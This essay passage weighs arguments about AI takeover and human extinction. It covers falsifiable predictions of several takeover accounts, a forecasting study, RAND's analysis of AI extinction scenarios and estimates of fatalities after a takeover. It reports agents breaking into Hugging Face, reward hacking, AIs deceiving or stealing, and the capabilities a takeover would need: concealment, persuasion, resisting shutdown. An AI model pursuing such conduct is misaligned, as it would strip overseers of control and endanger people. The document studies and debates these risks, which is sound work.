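A prediction without a date can still involve steps that people can check. A geologist may not know when a fault will cause a large earthquake, but she can measure whether strain is building along it. A commenter under the essay argues that some dangers might appear only in very capable AIs, so their absence today would be weak evidence that they won't appear later. That is possible, but anyone who argues this should also be cautious about citing today's misbehavior as evidence for the theory.

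The table lists what each account leads us to expect before a catastrophe and what would count against it.

| Account | What to expect beforehand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A single superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares) | AIs often pursue things their makers didn't intend, and remedies that work on weaker ones fail on much stronger ones | AIs far better than people at nearly all intellectual work act freely for years, and people can still correct them |
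| Takeover in stages (Karnofsky) | Copies cooperate against their instructions, and companies keep using AIs after catching some of them lying or stealing | People reliably find and remove such AIs, or AIs report one another |
| Gradual loss of influence (Kulveit and colleagues) | Labor's share of income falls, and people make fewer important decisions | AIs do most of the work for decades, and people can still take decisions back |
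| A long delay (Sokolsky) | AGI coexists peacefully with people for about 30 years | An AI manages without people much sooner |

The 2026 incidents fit the first two rows, but they also fit what Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025, when they named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks. In reward hacking, an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing this, so the attack doesn't settle which side is right. Evidence that AIs were hiding plans to take power over several months would be much harder to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' view.

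Some versions of the case set a deadline. In the structured argument for AGI ruin, the deadline is about five years after the invention of "STEM-level AGI". Human survival past that point would refute the claim, provided people agreed on when the five years began.

### What paired forecasters disagreed about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risks of AI. The two groups studied and debated the question for eight weeks. Everyone in the worried group was an expert in a relevant field, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute published the results in 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

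Neither group changed its estimate much. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's figure more than 150 times as high. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics'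 was 2450.

So timing explains much of the disagreement, but the study doesn't show that the groups agree about extinction in the long run. The thousand-year question covered more outcomes as well as more time, so a skeptic who expected people to survive in misery could have answered with a high probability while thinking extinction very unlikely. The groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

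The study had only 22 participants, so its figures can't represent experts or forecasters in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants, so the selection may have favored people with similar views.

The institute looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AIs could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. But the skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. Three years after their forecasts, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in demonstrated some of those abilities, but it didn't show that an AI could survive people's efforts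 to shut it down.

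## Whether loss of control would end in extinction

If people fail to correct course and AIs end up in control of the world, everyone might still live. The AIs could keep people comfortable, confine them to a few islands or ignore them. An AI could also attack, kill seven billion people and lose, leaving the survivors in charge. So the case for extinction risk needs a reason to think that losing control would lead to everyone's death.

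According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn how to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from a collapse that people survive but never recover from. They add that a population that could no longer have children wouldn't yet be extinct. If everyone became infertile tomorrow, the last person might die more than a century from now.

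Surveys often combine extinction with loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the probability AI researchers gave to AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expected AIs to rule over a healthy human population forever could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, three researchers at the American research organization RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and left aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous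 and spread out. They tested it on three threats.

| Threat | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Some people would probably survive even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. |
| Pathogens | They couldn't tell whether extinction was likely, but couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves. |
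| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | Gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it is unclear how an AI would help to bring this about. |

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people. More than 800,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would survive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. The survivors would also have to find one another, since 5,000 people scattered across the world in pairs might not last long.

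The geoengineering result came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But people could also produce the gases involved, so the result shows that extinction is physically possible, but not that AI makes it much more likely.

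The researchers concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says each scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out" and that none could happen by accident. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that it's not absurd to say AI could kill everyone.

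The study gives good reason to think that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. It gives less reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't kill everyone, because it might find a method the study didn't consider.

### How long it would take to kill the survivors

The study makes sudden extinction look unlikely. An AI that killed most people within a week would still have to keep running long enough to reach those in remote places. According to The Sociable, the researchers judged that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Like Sokolsky's supply-chain argument, this problem doesn't apply to an AI that waits until robots can run the power stations.

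The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

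The example leaves out the four days of fighting before the bombing, which also contributed to the surrender. But the occupation that followed supports the Observatory's point. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, mostly from 1942 onward, when they already controlled the police, the railways and the population records. Killing on that scale was much easier after the conquest than during it. Most of the population survived, however, because the occupiers did not want to kill everyone and wanted Dutch workers and factories. An AI in control would likewise need a reason to kill people, or at least no reason to keep them alive.

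*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a way to describe the period after a takeover. If m(t) is the risk of extinction at time t, counted from the takeover, the chance that humanity is still alive at time t is:

M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

For example, if the risk stays at 1% a year, people have about a 37% chance of surviving for a century, and they are certain to die out eventually, after 100 years on average. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, they have about an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely. Nobody has measured m(t), but in the formula people's survival depends heavily on whether the danger fades once AIs are secure, as well as on how great it is at first.

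The study's conclusion about nuclear war also depends on what happens after the war. Vermeer says the survivors might be able to rebuild the species. That is plausible if the AI stops working when the power fails, but much less so if it still has factories and weapons and is hunting the survivors. In the pathogen scenario, the researchers do consider an AI that hunts down isolated groups. They also acknowledge that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But an AI might not bother to pursue a few thousand farmers who couldn't threaten it.

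### An AI indifferent to its own survival

An AI that didn't care whether it survived wouldn't have to wait for robots to replace the people who maintain its computers. Sokolsky replies that it would still need decades to develop new weapons, and would only somewhat raise the risk of nuclear war.

His answer about nuclear war is weak on its own. Few people can start one, and hardly any of them want to, so an AI with that goal could add a great deal to the danger. The RAND study gives a better answer, which is that such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone. If the AI lost power when the grid failed, it couldn't kill the survivors.

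So even an AI that didn't value its own survival would usually have to survive for a while to cause extinction. The exception is a disaster that continues by itself. Vermeer notes that the most powerful greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep heating the planet long after the AI that released them had stopped working. In that case, the researchers' requirement that an AI keep running without people seems less convincing, although the AI would still have to organize an enormous amount of manufacturing first.

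It's also unclear why an AI would be indifferent to its own survival and still want everyone dead. Most goals give an AI a reason to survive, or to leave behind another AI that shares those goals. An AI that cares only about getting a high score by Friday has no reason to care whether it exists on Saturday, but it also has no reason to try to exterminate humanity. An AI built by people who wanted to cause extinction might be more likely to want everyone dead without caring about its own survival.

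### Extinction without an attack

People could also die out if AIs, or the companies that own them, used up what people need to live. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish. If covering a field with solar panels would earn a company a hundred times what growing wheat there would earn a farmer, the company would outbid the farmer. Businesses might also stop maintaining infrastructure that only people need, such as water-treatment plants.

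High prices alone probably wouldn't kill everyone. People who already owned farmland could keep it and grow their own food, and Vermeer's few thousand survivors wouldn't need much land. For competition over resources to cause extinction, somebody would also have to take the land from its owners or make it impossible to farm.

Industry could do that by accident. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, as Binder thinks physical production could in an automated economy, it would reach about 20,000 terawatts in ten years. If the energy came from nuclear power, the heat would warm the planet by roughly 10°C. After another three years, industry would be giving off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the sun. (Solar power would add much less heat, because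 most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but the panels would take up land.)

This could happen without anyone wanting people dead. The heat would reach every island and mountain valley, so nobody would have to hunt down survivors. But industry would have to keep growing after its effects had become obvious. People who still had power would surely try to stop the growth. AIs that had taken power would stop it only if they cared about the result or if the heat damaged their own machines.

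A researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* writes in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future) that humanity could go extinct quickly, because of a rogue AI, or more gradually. The researcher thinks complete disempowerment followed by extinction could be more likely than not unless people change course.

### Whether AIs would spare people

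Yudkowsky and Soares think survival is very unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book, they write that an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources to pursue some goal of its own. They don't claim to be certain. They compare the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him.

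In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives more detailed reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to people might kill them. It could burn living things for fuel. It might also surround the sun with machines to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and it could be easier to kill them than to watch them forever. The AI wouldn't need people as trading partners, since it could use the same atoms to make something more useful. Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

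Energy seems a poor reason for an AI to exterminate people. By Soares's rough figure, which he gives from memory, burning every living thing on a square meter of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. A commenter also argues that a civilization run by superintelligences could easily assign several AI guards to every person, so it wouldn't need to kill people to prevent them from building a rival. Freezing or overheating the planet is a more serious danger, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to avoid it.

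Christiano replies in the comments that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them. He guesses that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly because it could expand into space perhaps a month sooner. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many things they hardly care about. He thinks it's hard to be confident that an AI wouldn't care even that much about the civilization that created it.

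Soares answers that making an AI care a little about people is almost as hard as making it care the way we want. The AI might also care about something only roughly like people. He suggests that humans trying to preserve nature might still change it to stop wild animals from suffering, and that an AI might likewise replace us with an improved copy. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI's slight concern for people would keep them safe, but it doesn't justify near certainty that everyone would die.

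Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that, if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people would die on average and the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25%.

| Cause | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| AIs expand industry and destroy what people need | 15% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone | 5% |
| AIs actively want people dead, or want to change them beyond recognition | 4% |

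The largest figure depends mainly on whether AIs would care about people at all. The author thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough, which gives about a 68% chance that the motive would keep people alive. It might come from the AI's training, or from a belief that aliens it met later would reward it for sparing people. A commenter puts the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15%, which lowers the result to about 10% if the 80% stays the same. No AI has taken power, so neither result rests on evidence from such a case.

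Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not save them. It might be in a hurry, or never act on such a minor goal. It might keep a few people alive in a shelter while it destroyed everything outside. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict between AIs. An AI at war with an equally powerful rival can't risk losing a month to protect the climate, because the rival might use that month to win.

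A slower takeover by weaker AIs could kill more people than a quick one by a superintelligence, because a superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone without killing many people, while AIs of roughly human ability might have to kill a large part of the population to be sure of winning. Redwood Research adds that AIs might keep people alive as allies for a time. That would protect people only while the AIs had a use for them.

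The author at Redwood Research thinks people should act much the same now whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humanity would lose most of its future either way. A commenter on Soares's post says most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For them, the difference between 10% and 90% matters a great deal.
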